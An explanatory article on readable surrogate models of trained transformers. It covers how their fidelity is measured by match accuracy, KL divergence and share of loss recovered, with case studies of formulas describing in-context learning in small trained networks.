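# Readable surrogate models of trained transformers and how their fidelity is checked

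## What a surrogate model is and how its fidelity is measured

A transformer is a type of neural network that turns a sequence of words or other symbols into predictions, and nearly all current language models are transformers. Training sets the network's weights, which number in the thousands for a toy example and in the billions for a language model, and nobody can tell what the network computes just by looking at them. A surrogate model is a formula, a set of rules or a short program that a person can read and that stands in for a trained transformer or part of one. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the general recipe, which is to approximate the complicated function $f$ that the network computes with a simpler function $g$ from a chosen class, such as linear formulas. The network that computes $f$ is called the original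 model. Fidelity is how closely the behaviour of $g$ follows that of $f$.

Whether findings about a surrogate also hold for the original model depends on how similarly the two behave and whether they arrive at their outputs in the same way. Most published fidelity measurements compare behaviour, but understanding them requires some knowledge of how a transformer works internally.

### How a transformer turns tokens into predictions

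Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The network replaces each token with a vector of numbers, its embedding, and in many designs adds another vector that encodes the token's position. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on bracket sequences, using vectors with 32 entries. Large language models use vectors with thousands of entries.

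From this point on, each position in the sequence has one running vector. Every later part of the network takes that vector as input and adds its output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Because the parts interact only through these sums, a researcher can replace one part with a surrogate and leave the rest of the network running.

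Attention heads move information between positions. At each position a head multiplies the running vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ is a score for how much position $i$ should draw on position $j$. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, give the standard formula for turning all the scores into weights:

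$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The rows of $Q$ and $K$ are the queries and keys, and $d_k$ is their length. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores in a moderate range when the vectors are long (some authors omit the divisor, since the learned weights can absorb it). The softmax exponentiates every score in a row and divides by the row's total, so the entries in each row of $A$ are positive and sum to one. For example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which give attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The matrix $A$ is the head's attention pattern. In GPT-type models, a mask sets the weights for later positions to zero, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. BERT has no such mask.

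The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that this splits a head's work into two separable jobs. The queries and keys determine which positions supply information, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what gets copied from them. A surrogate can therefore replace only the attention pattern and keep the original values. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up.

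A feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, follows the attention heads and works on each position separately. In the version that Friedman and colleagues use, it computes $\sigma(xW_1)W_2$, where $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. Most transformers also rescale the running vector before each step (layer normalization), which many analyses omit or approximate. An unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one number per vocabulary item, and another softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token.

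A transformer with no layers is readable as it stands. Elhage and colleagues write it as $W_U W_E$, the unembedding matrix times the embedding matrix, which amounts to a table of how likely each token is to follow another. The table shows, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Adding layers creates many more routes from input to output, so the table no longer describes the whole model.

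### What separates one surrogate from another

A surrogate can cover a whole network or a single attention head. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate entire small transformers into programs in a dialect of RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Hayes and colleagues write a separate Python function for each attention head that takes the text and returns an attention pattern. Working head by head is practical for models with billions of weights, but it doesn't explain the feed-forward layers or the contents of the values.

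Methods also differ in what they build the surrogate from. Huang and colleagues start from the weights. They prove that, if the normalization steps of a GPT-2-style transformer behave linearly, its matrices can be multiplied out into a program with exactly the same input-output behaviour. The program's size is exponential in the size of the network, so it is too large to read, and a second stage prunes it. The pruned program is no longer guaranteed to match the transformer, so they have to measure how closely it does. Hayes and colleagues use attention patterns recorded on sample texts instead of the weights. They have a language model propose functions that would produce similar patterns, then keep the functions whose predicted patterns overlap most with the real ones, as measured by intersection-over-union. A surrogate fitted this way depends on the texts used to fit it. Friedman and colleagues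 take an approach between these two, using 1,000 training sequences to compress the network's own queries and keys. They find that such simplifications can match the network on familiar inputs but fail to match it on unfamiliar ones.

All of these methods look for a surrogate after the network has been trained. The alternative is to constrain the architecture before training so that the trained weights convert directly into a program. Fidelity is then much less of a problem, but the program explains only the constrained network, not the ordinary transformer that most people would have trained instead.

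### Early history

Surrogates are older than transformers. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queried neural networks to build decision trees, and distinguished a tree's fidelity to its network from its accuracy. Omlin and Giles (1996) extracted finite automata, machines that move between a limited number of states, from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. Their networks had eight hidden values. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extracted automata from larger recurrent networks by searching for inputs on which automaton and network disagree. For classifiers in general, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a small linear formula around a single input $x$.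 It minimizes $\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$, which is the formula's infidelity near $x$ plus a penalty for complexity, and does not guarantee fidelity for inputs further away. The best-known early case for transformers is the account of modular addition by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their one-layer network takes two numbers $a$ and $b$ and outputs the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 113. It represents the numbers as angles and adds the angles. Its logit for each candidate answer $c$ is close to $\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(2\pi k(a+b-c)/113\right)$, where $k$ takes only five values and all five cosines peak at the correct answer.

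### Accuracy and agreement

Task accuracy is the share of inputs that a model gets right. Match accuracy is the share on which surrogate and original give the same answer, right or wrong. With $y_i$ for the correct answer to input $x_i$, and $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ for the top answers of original and surrogate:

$$\text{accuracy}(g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\hat g(x_i)=y_i] \qquad \text{match}(f,g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\hat g(x_i)=\hat f(x_i)]$$

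A surrogate can be exactly as accurate as its original and still disagree with it on many inputs. Suppose both are yes-or-no classifiers, and each is right on 90 of 100 inputs. If they err on the same ten inputs, they agree on all 100. If they have no errors in common, they agree on only 80. If their errors are statistically independent, the expected agreement is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1$, or 82%.

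Two models can also agree often just because both are accurate. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), a study of small networks that imitate larger ones, gives the example of three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, but the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%, though neither has learned from the other. The paper's remedy is to train a second imitator by the same procedure on an independent teacher, as a control, and check whether the first imitator agrees with the first teacher more often than the control does. If both agree with that teacher equally often, the agreement comes from general competence. The same check would make sense for readable surrogates of any network that is good at its task.

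For sequences, measured fidelity depends on whether agreement is counted per position or per whole sequence. A surrogate that agrees with the original on 99% of positions, with independent errors, agrees on every position of a 50-token sequence with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. Real errors are rarely independent. With the same per-position agreement, whole-sequence agreement could be as high as 99% if the errors are concentrated in as few sequences as possible, or as low as 50% if they are spread across as many as possible. Huang and colleagues use the stricter whole-sequence measure, counting an input as a match only if the program gives the same top prediction as the original at every position on which the original was trained. They accept a program as faithful if at least 90% of inputs match. For 50 scored positions with independent errors, that threshold corresponds to about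 99.8% agreement per position.

### Differences in probability

Match accuracy registers only the top answer and ignores how probable the model makes it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full distributions. With $p$ for the original model's probabilities and $q$ for the surrogate's, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers $v$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the original gives 51% to "yes" and 49% to "no". A surrogate with 99% and 1% has the same top answer, so it counts as a match, yet the divergence is 1.57. A surrogate with 49% and 51% counts as a mismatch, with a divergence of 0.0008. For most purposes the mismatched surrogate is the better description.

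The divergence is infinite if a rule-based surrogate assigns probability zero to an answer that has nonzero probability under the original model. Researchers therefore have to soften the rules before scoring them, and the amount of softening affects the score.

### Substitution and the share of loss recovered

A surrogate for a single head makes no predictions of its own, so researchers test it by substitution: they put it into the running network in place of the head and measure how the network's output changes. The usual yardstick is the cross-entropy loss $H$, the average of $-\ln p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is $e^{H}$. A perplexity of 20 is what a model would get by guessing evenly among 20 tokens. If substitution raises the loss from $H_{\text{orig}}$ to $H_{\text{sur}}$, the relative increase in perplexity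 is

$$e^{\,H_{\text{sur}}-H_{\text{orig}}}-1$$

A small increase proves little by itself, because the network may hardly have needed the head. Hayes and colleagues therefore also ablate the same heads, setting their contributions to zero, and compare the damage. Many authors fold this comparison into a single number, the share of loss recovered. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define it in a form equivalent to

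$$R=\frac{H_{\text{abl}}-H_{\text{sur}}}{H_{\text{abl}}-H_{\text{orig}}}$$

where $H_{\text{abl}}$ is the loss after ablation. With losses of 3.0 for the original network, 5.0 after ablation and 3.2 with the surrogate, $R$ is $1.8/2.0$, or 90%. The same surrogate raises perplexity from about 20.1 to 24.5, an increase of 22%. Neither figure is wrong, but 90% recovered sounds a good deal better than 22% worse.

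Much of the experience with this measure comes from work on sparse autoencoders, which Karvonen and colleagues evaluate. These auxiliary networks rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few directions, many of which people can interpret. Experience with the measure is mixed, and the trouble is that the share recovered depends on the ablated loss. With the same surrogate as in the example, the share would rise to 98% if ablation gave a loss of 13.0 and fall to 33% if it gave 3.3.

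*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports an autoencoder for GPT-4 that recovers 98.2% of the loss relative to zero-ablation, but with the autoencoder in place, GPT-4's loss was only as good as that of a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute. Setting the whole residual stream to zero does so much damage that almost any substitute scores well by comparison. For the same reason, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that percentages are hard to compare between different parts of a network. A substitute for the residual stream can score higher than a substitute for one attention layer and still do more damage, because zeroing the residual stream is far more harmful than zeroing the layer.

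A common alternative is mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopts it on the grounds that zero vectors push a modern network into states unlike any it normally reaches, which inflates the apparent importance of the removed component. Removing a head can also make it look less important than it is, because later heads sometimes compensate, an effect known as self-repair. A percentage of loss recovered is hard to interpret unless the authors state which ablation they used and the loss it produced.

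One can build the same kind of ratio from KL divergence. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, did so for one attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 heads. By their account the head's main role is to lower the probability of a token when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. They removed everything the head does except this, and computed

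$$1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\text{sur}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{abl}}}$$

where the numerator is the average divergence from the intact model when only the described behaviour remains, and the denominator is the average divergence after mean ablation of the head's direct effect on the output. The result was 76.9%, rising to 88.1% in the one percent of cases where removing the head mattered most. Divergence has an advantage over loss here. A surrogate that improves half of the network's predictions and spoils the other half can leave the average loss unchanged, whereas every departure from the original adds to the divergence.

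### Accurate, matching and correctly labelled

Someone who presents a surrogate may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. They may be claiming that the surrogate performs the task well, that it behaves like the original model, or that the labels on its components correctly describe what those components do in the original.

The modular addition network shows that a surrogate can be more accurate than the network it describes without matching it exactly. The five-cosine formula of Nanda and colleagues accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When they replaced the logits with the formula, the test loss fell from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$. This suggests that the formula captures the useful part of the computation, but it also shows that the formula leaves something out, since a perfect copy would have had the same loss. If a network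 makes mistakes, a faithful surrogate has to make the same ones.

Accuracy and matching also depend on which inputs the test includes. Weiss and colleagues examined recurrent networks that had scored 100% on training and test data for simple formal languages. They extracted automata from the networks, found that some had not learned the intended language, and produced short inputs that these networks got wrong. If the intended rule had been used as a surrogate for one of these networks, it would have had perfect accuracy and a perfect match on the test set.

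The claim about labels is harder to check, because different computations can have identical outputs. A program can find the larger of two numbers by comparing them, or it can compute $(a+b+|a-b|)/2$. Testing outputs cannot distinguish the two methods, but only the formula contains a quantity that could be labeled "sum". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts follow-up work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. An account that is correct for one network may therefore match another network's answers but be wrong about how that network computes them.

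Evidence about labels has to come from inside the original model, usually from interventions. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies in their formula from the network's computation, performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. These results support the trigonometric reading considerably more strongly than the 95% fit does, because they show that the network relies on the quantities in the formula.

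Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, distinguish between matching a model's outputs and matching its mechanisms. Working with language models at Anthropic, they replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with more interpretable components. The resulting "replacement model" gave the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which they had restricted to cases where the original was right but less than 80% confident. To study a single prompt, they also added the remaining errors back in as fixed corrections. This makes the outputs identical by construction, but they state that it does not guarantee the same mechanisms. To test the mechanisms, they perturbed an internal quantity in the original model and checked whether the rest of the network changed as the surrogate predicted. The changes generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with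 some deviations.

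## Formulas for transformers that learn from examples in the prompt

A language model given a few worked examples in its prompt can often handle a new case of the same kind, although its weights do not change. Researchers call this in-context learning. A surrogate for it has to describe a procedure that takes the examples in the prompt as variables and also works for examples that never came up in training. The formulas below describe small transformers that researchers trained from scratch on artificial tasks, where the experimenter controls every example and knows the best possible answer.

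### Matching an item to its copy in the prompt

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) trained a network with one attention layer and a feed-forward part to label items. Each item is a random vector $x$ of 63 numbers with norm close to one, and its label $\ell$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. Before training, they fixed a set of $K$ labeled items. Each prompt contained $N=100$ labeled items from this set, followed by a target item with its label blanked out.

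During training, the 100 items in the prompt always included a copy of the target, so the network could either find the copy and use its label or ignore the prompt and memorize all $K$ labels. To see which it did, Nguyen and Reddy tested the trained network on new items, which it could label only by finding the copy, and on familiar targets with no copy in the prompt, which required memory. The network memorized the labels when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 items and used the copy when it had far more.

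Their surrogate, which they call the minimal model, reduces the attention layer to two numbers. Write each token as $t_j=(x_j,\ell_j)$ and the target as $t_{N+1}=(x_{N+1},0)$. The target's score for context token $j$ is

$$t_j^{\top}\,W_K^{\top}W_Q\,t_{N+1}$$

The matrix in the middle has blocks that compare items with items, items with labels and labels with labels. The target's label entry is zero, so the blocks that multiply it add nothing to the score (provided one leaves out layer normalization, as the minimal model does). Another block would let the labels in the prompt interact with the target's content. Labels are random, so this is no help in finding the copy, and the minimal model sets the block to zero. That leaves the block that compares item content with item content. Items point in every direction equally often, which makes the identity matrix times a single strength $\beta$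 the natural choice. The value matrix only has to read out the label, with some strength $w$:

$$W_K^{\top}W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}\beta I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&w\end{pmatrix}$$

One more assumption concerns the feed-forward part. In the real network it receives the target and the attention output added together, and can mix them in complicated ways. In the minimal model it sees only the target item and produces a logit $z_{\text{MLP}}$ from memory, to which the attention head adds its own:

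$$z_{\text{att}}=w\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{e^{\beta\,x_j\cdot x_{N+1}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\beta\,x_k\cdot x_{N+1}}}\;\ell_j\qquad P(\ell_{N+1}=+1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{att}}+z_{\text{MLP}})}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how sharply attention concentrates on similar items, and $w$ sets how much the retrieved label counts. Only this half of the surrogate is readable, because the memorizing half is still a three-layer network with 512 hidden units.

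Take a prompt with three items, $\beta=3$ and $w=4$. Suppose the target's dot products with the three are 1.0, 0.1 and $-0.1$, and their labels are $+1$, $-1$ and $-1$. (Values around 0.1 are typical for unrelated random vectors of 63 numbers.)

1. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives scores of 3.0, 0.3 and $-0.3$.
2. Their exponentials are 20.09, 1.35 and 0.74, which sum to 22.18.
3. The attention weights are therefore 0.906, 0.061 and 0.033.
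4. The weighted sum of the labels is $0.906-0.061-0.033=0.811$, and multiplying by $w$ gives $z_{\text{att}}=3.25$.
5. If the feed-forward part has memorized nothing, the probability of $+1$ is 96%.

With $\beta=0$, all three items would get equal weight, so the two negative labels would outweigh the positive one and the probability of $+1$ would fall to 21%. If $\beta=3$ but the feed-forward part contributes $-2$ from memory, the probability is 78%. If the prompt has 100 items and 99 are unrelated to the target, $\beta=3$ puts only about 17% of the attention on the copy, so a longer prompt needs a larger $\beta$ to keep attention there.

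### Testing the minimal model on the original network

Nguyen and Reddy worked out how $\beta$ and $w$ grow from near zero during training:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta}-c_2w\right)\qquad\frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}$$

Here $c_1$ is the average probability that the feed-forward part alone assigns to the wrong label. It starts near one half and falls toward zero as the network memorizes. The coefficient $c_2$ also depends only on the feed-forward part and lies between 0 and 1. $\beta$ grows faster when $w$ is larger, and vice versa, so matching appears suddenly after a long plateau. Because of the factor $c_1/N$, long prompts delay matching, and matching never appears if the network memorizes everything first.

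Without memorization, the time until matching appears is proportional to $Ne^{-\beta_0}$, where $\beta_0$ is the initial value of $\beta$. In separate runs, Nguyen and Reddy trained the feed-forward part alone and found that the time it takes to memorize $K$ items grows roughly as $K^{0.7}$. The network should switch from memorizing to matching at the $K^*$ where the two times are equal. This gives $K^{*}\propto N^{1/0.7}\approx N^{1.43}$, so doubling the prompt length $N$ should multiply the threshold by about 2.7.

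They tested this and five other predictions on the original transformer, with its full matrices and layer normalization.

| Prediction from the minimal model | Result in the original transformer |
|---|---|
| The threshold $K^*$ grows as $N^{1.43}$ | The fitted exponent is 1.41 |
| Time until matching appears grows linearly with $N$ | Median times are linear in $N$, with about 100 runs per prompt length |
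| This time has a long-tailed distribution across runs | Long tails appear at every prompt length |
| Near the threshold, a run acquires matching fairly early or not at all | About 250 runs fall into two groups, with few in between |
| Once matching appears, loss on targets without a copy is about $-\tfrac12\ln$ of the loss on new items with a copy | The two losses follow this curve closely in runs that later lose the ability to match |
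| Matching often fails to develop if every prompt has equal numbers of $+1$ and $-1$ labels | Far fewer runs acquire it, with about 20 runs for each $K$ |

The exponent is impressive because the 0.7 came from networks with no attention layer. The relation between the two losses bears more directly on what $w$ means. When a copy is present and attention is sharp, the logit favors the correct label by about $w$, and the loss is about $e^{-w}$. When no copy is present, attention falls on an unrelated item whose label is wrong half the time, so the average loss is about $w/2$. If $w$ is 6, the losses should be about 0.0025 and 3. The data fit this curve, which suggests that one retrieval strength governs both kinds of error.

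However, all six tests concern the course of training or average losses. None measures match accuracy between the minimal model and the transformer or checks whether the trained query-key matrix looks like $\beta$ times an identity block. A matrix with unequal numbers along the diagonal would also match copies, and might well pass the same tests. Nguyen and Reddy call the minimal model phenomenological and stress that they did not derive it from the transformer. They based its form on what the task requires and then checked its consequences.

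### Least squares by way of layer normalization

Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, looked inside the trained network for the terms of a known formula. Each prompt contained 50 points $(x_n,y_n)$ scattered around a random straight line, followed by a query $u$. The training target was the height at $u$ of the least-squares line, the line that minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points:

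$$\hat y(u)=\bar y+\frac{C}{V}\,(u-\bar x)$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the $x_n$ and $y_n$ over the 50 points, $V$ is the variance of the $x_n$, and $C$ is the covariance of the $x_n$ and $y_n$. The slope of the line is $C/V$.

The attention layers in this network have no softmax, so they can multiply and add but not divide. Many earlier constructions avoided division by approaching the slope in repeated small steps, as gradient descent does. Hagiwara used layer normalization to divide, an idea from Akyürek and colleagues (2022), and built a solution by hand with two layers, two heads per layer and four numbers per position. The first layer subtracts the averages. The second layer's heads produce a row of the form $(V,\,s,\,-s,\,-V)$, where $s$ is a very small multiple of $C(u-\bar x)$. Normalization divides the row by its standard deviation, which is almost exactly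 $V/\sqrt2$ because $s$ is so small. With $V=2$ and $s=0.01$, the row $(2,\,0.01,\,-0.01,\,-2)$ becomes approximately $(1.41,\,0.0071,\,-0.0071,\,-1.41)$. The small entries are now proportional to $C(u-\bar x)/V$, and the output weights scale them back up.

A hand-built solution shows only that the architecture can compute the formula. To test whether training produces such a solution, Hagiwara trained ten networks of this size, with a penalty that pushes unneeded input and output weights toward zero. He then correlated $1/V$ with the reciprocal of the standard deviation that the second layer's normalization divides by, using 1,000 new prompts. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in only two networks. In the others it ranged from about zero to 0.73, and one of these, with a correlation of 0.51, had the lowest test error of the ten. Several networks therefore approximated the least-squares answer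 about as well as those two without clear signs of using the normalization to divide by $V$.

Hagiwara examined one of the two clear cases further. At the end of this network there are 204 numbers, four for each of the 51 positions, and the output is a weighted sum of them. One number at the query's position has by far the largest weight. Hagiwara regressed this number, $z$, on the terms of the least-squares formula over 1,000 new prompts. The result was

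$$z\approx0.0025-0.0016\,(u-\bar x)-0.2436\,\bar y-0.2250\,\frac{C}{V}(u-\bar x)$$

The correlation between $z$ and this fitted expression was 0.995. The two terms that belong in the formula got large coefficients, and the other two got coefficients close to zero. The large coefficients are negative, which does not matter because the output weight can reverse the sign.

In the exact formula, however, $\bar y$ and the slope term have the same coefficient. Here the coefficient of $\bar y$ is about 8% larger in magnitude. With 1,000 prompts and such a close fit, sampling error would explain a gap of perhaps 1%. Rescaling $z$ to correct the $\bar y$ term leaves the slope at only 92% of its proper value, so the line is too flat.

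An error like this barely changes the correlation. If the two terms vary independently and by similar amounts, as they nearly do here, shrinking one of them by 8% lowers the correlation with the exact formula only from 1 to 0.9992. Halving it would still leave a correlation of about 0.95. Consistent with this, Hagiwara found that the correlation of $z$ with the exact least-squares answer, ignoring the sign, was 0.994, barely below the 0.995 for freely chosen coefficients. Even a correlation of 0.994 leaves a typical error of about 11% of the standard deviation.

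The network as a whole was much more accurate than this one internal number. Its average squared error was 0.00072, or a typical error of about 2% of the spread of the answers. The remaining 203 numbers must therefore supply a correction, and Hagiwara also suspects that some of them compensate for errors in the main route. The least-squares formula describes the network's output very well, but the route through layer normalization explains only part of how one network computes that output. Hagiwara drew the queries from the same distribution as the training inputs and leaves open what happens with more distant queries.

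### A mixture of two Bayesian predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, looked for one formula that predicts the outputs of many networks at many points in training, without using the networks' weights. Two of their three tasks were linear regression with several input variables and a version of Nguyen and Reddy's labeling task with noise added to the items. In the third and simplest task, each prompt is a sequence of balls drawn from one of $D$ urns, and the network predicts the type of the next ball.

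For each task they wrote down two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor $M$ assumes that the prompt comes from one of the $D$ training urns. It computes how probable each urn is given the draws so far, then averages the urns' proportions, weighted by those probabilities. The generalizing predictor $G$ assumes that any urn is possible. It adds one to the count of each ball type in the prompt and predicts in proportion to the totals. Both predictors follow Bayes' rule under their own assumptions.

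The surrogate is a weighted average of the two:

$$h=\sigma(\eta)\,M+\bigl(1-\sigma(\eta)\bigr)\,G\qquad\sigma(\eta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

Suppose there are two training urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and the draws so far are red, red and blue. The first urn is four times as likely to have produced them, so $M$ gives red a probability of $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68\%$. The count-based predictor gives $(2+1)/(3+2)=60\%$. With $\eta=1$ the memorizing predictor has a weight of 0.73, so the surrogate gives 66%.

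The formula also specifies how $\eta$ depends on the number of training steps $T$ and the number of tasks $D$:

$$\eta=\gamma\,T^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\ln 2\left(K_M(D)^{\beta}-K_G(D)^{\beta}\right)$$

This is the log odds in favor of $M$, in the usual Bayesian form of evidence plus prior. $\Delta L$ is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the complexity of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate them by compressing each predictor's code and any data it needs as far as standard compression programs can. The memorizing predictor must store every task, so $K_M$ grows with $D$.

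The formula has three free parameters: $\alpha$ makes evidence grow more slowly than the number of training steps, $\gamma$ sets the overall weight of the evidence, and $\beta$ (unrelated to Nguyen and Reddy's matching strength) adjusts how strongly complexity counts. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the formula favors $G$. With more training, the evidence term grows and the formula switches to favoring $M$. This switch takes longer when there are more tasks to store.

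Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 maps. Each map covers one combination of task, prompt length, task dimension and network width, and contains checkpoints from 11 training runs. They fitted the three parameters on 80% of the combinations of $T$ and $D$ and held out the rest. An earlier method estimated the mixing weight separately at every point. They calculate that it would need more than 900 fitted numbers for many of these maps.

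On average, the surrogate's predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.97 with the networks' outputs in regression, an agreement of 0.92 in labeling, and a rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn task. These figures are not directly comparable, since a rank correlation depends only on order and would be just as high if the surrogate's probabilities were all too extreme in the same way. Part of the fit is also easy to achieve, because almost any mixing weight works where $M$ and $G$ give similar predictions, as in the urn example. A more demanding check compares the surrogate's weight for $M$ with where each network's behavior lies between the two predictors, on a scale from 0 (identical to $G$) to 1 (identical to $M$). The two correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 in all three tasks, although Wurgaft and colleagues had not fitted the weight to that scale.

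Taken literally, the formula implies that an untrained network generalizes perfectly, so it is applied only once some mixture of $M$ and $G$ describes the network reasonably well. The complexity estimate failed in three of the labeling conditions, and the code size of the generalizing predictor was multiplied by five to correct it. The surrogate was fitted and tested only on prompts from tasks in the training set. New tasks would be a harder test because $M$ and $G$ can differ much more on them.

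The formula also predicts when a network will switch from generalizing to memorizing. The predicted times grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and most of the observed times were close to them. The last two, from runs of up to ten million steps, deviated because the networks moved toward memorization more slowly than predicted.

### Reading weights and fitting behavior

A formula for the weights can fail in ways that a formula for the outputs cannot. Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, derived what the weights of a one-layer network without softmax should become when it learns linear regression from prompts. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the product of two blocks of the trained weight matrices should approach

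$$\left(\frac{N+1}{N}\,\Sigma+\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{N}\,I\right)^{-1}$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the input variances. For ten independent inputs of variance one and 50 examples per prompt, this is the identity matrix times $1/1.22$, or 0.82. A trained network with 0.7 in those places would refute the formula, however good its answers were. Mainali and Teixeira compared the predicted matrix with the learned one in simulation and found close agreement. The price is a very simple network, with no softmax, normalization or feed-forward layer, and input data chosen to make the equations solvable.

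Wurgaft and colleagues' formula covers ordinary transformers and can predict the behavior of networks that nobody has trained yet. But nobody has located its quantities inside a network. One of them, a compressed file size, is a property of code that the researchers wrote, and the formula's fit doesn't show that a transformer computes $M$ and $G$ separately and then averages them. The researchers acknowledge this and leave open how a network would weight the two.

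Two surrogates can explain the same behavior with different quantities. Networks often learn to use examples in the prompt, then gradually lose this ability as training continues. In Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model, the loss occurs because weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, shrinks $w$ once memorized labels have made matching unnecessary. Without weight decay, $w$ keeps growing and the ability stays. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no term for weight decay. In their account, the ability is lost because evidence for the memorizing predictor eventually outweighs its complexity. Varying the weight decay on the attention layer is a better test of these accounts than fitting more output curves from similar runs, which would not distinguish them. When Nguyen and Reddy varied it in their transformer, stronger decay made the ability disappear sooner. This supports their account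 for their network but doesn't rule out the other process in other networks.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined both outputs and attention patterns. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, with a fixed number of possible sets of transition probabilities. They compared the outputs with four Bayesian predictors, which either memorize or generalize and use the frequencies of either single symbols or neighboring pairs, and separately measured what the attention heads attend to. When the outputs matched the generalizing predictor that uses pairs, the second layer attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, as an induction head does, whereas it spread its attention widely when the outputs matched the memorizing predictor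 that uses pairs.

For pairs, behavior and attention changed together, but for single symbols they were less informative. When there are many sets of transition probabilities, both single-symbol predictors give nearly uniform predictions, so a network can be close to both at once. The attention measurements are also similar in the generalizing and memorizing cases. Gibson and colleagues distinguished the two cases by tracing circuits, mean-ablating one internal connection at a time and measuring how much the output changed. In the generalizing case, the current symbol played almost no role, while in the memorizing case, the network combined the current symbol with the symbol frequencies to retrieve stored transition probabilities.

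Gibson and colleagues' results also limit how far Nguyen and Reddy's account extends. In the one-layer network, the relative speed of memorizing and matching was enough to explain the threshold, and the network could have memorized far more than it did. Gibson and colleagues found a similar race in the two-layer network, but they also found evidence for a second threshold. Above it, the network seems unable to store the training tasks reliably and keeps generalizing however long it is trained. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, they found that under some architectural conditions the same kind of circuit can also produce the best generalizing predictions, without an induction head.

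## A formula with two numbers per word for text classifiers

The formulas for in-context learning describe networks that researchers trained on artificial tasks. Many transformers in everyday use are text classifiers, such as models that label a film review positive or negative, and the usual surrogates for these are sums. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the common form as

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i z_i$$

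where $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if someone has removed it, and $\phi_i$ is the word's contribution. LIME has this form. So do SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output score back through the network's layers. The methods differ in how they compute $\phi_i$.

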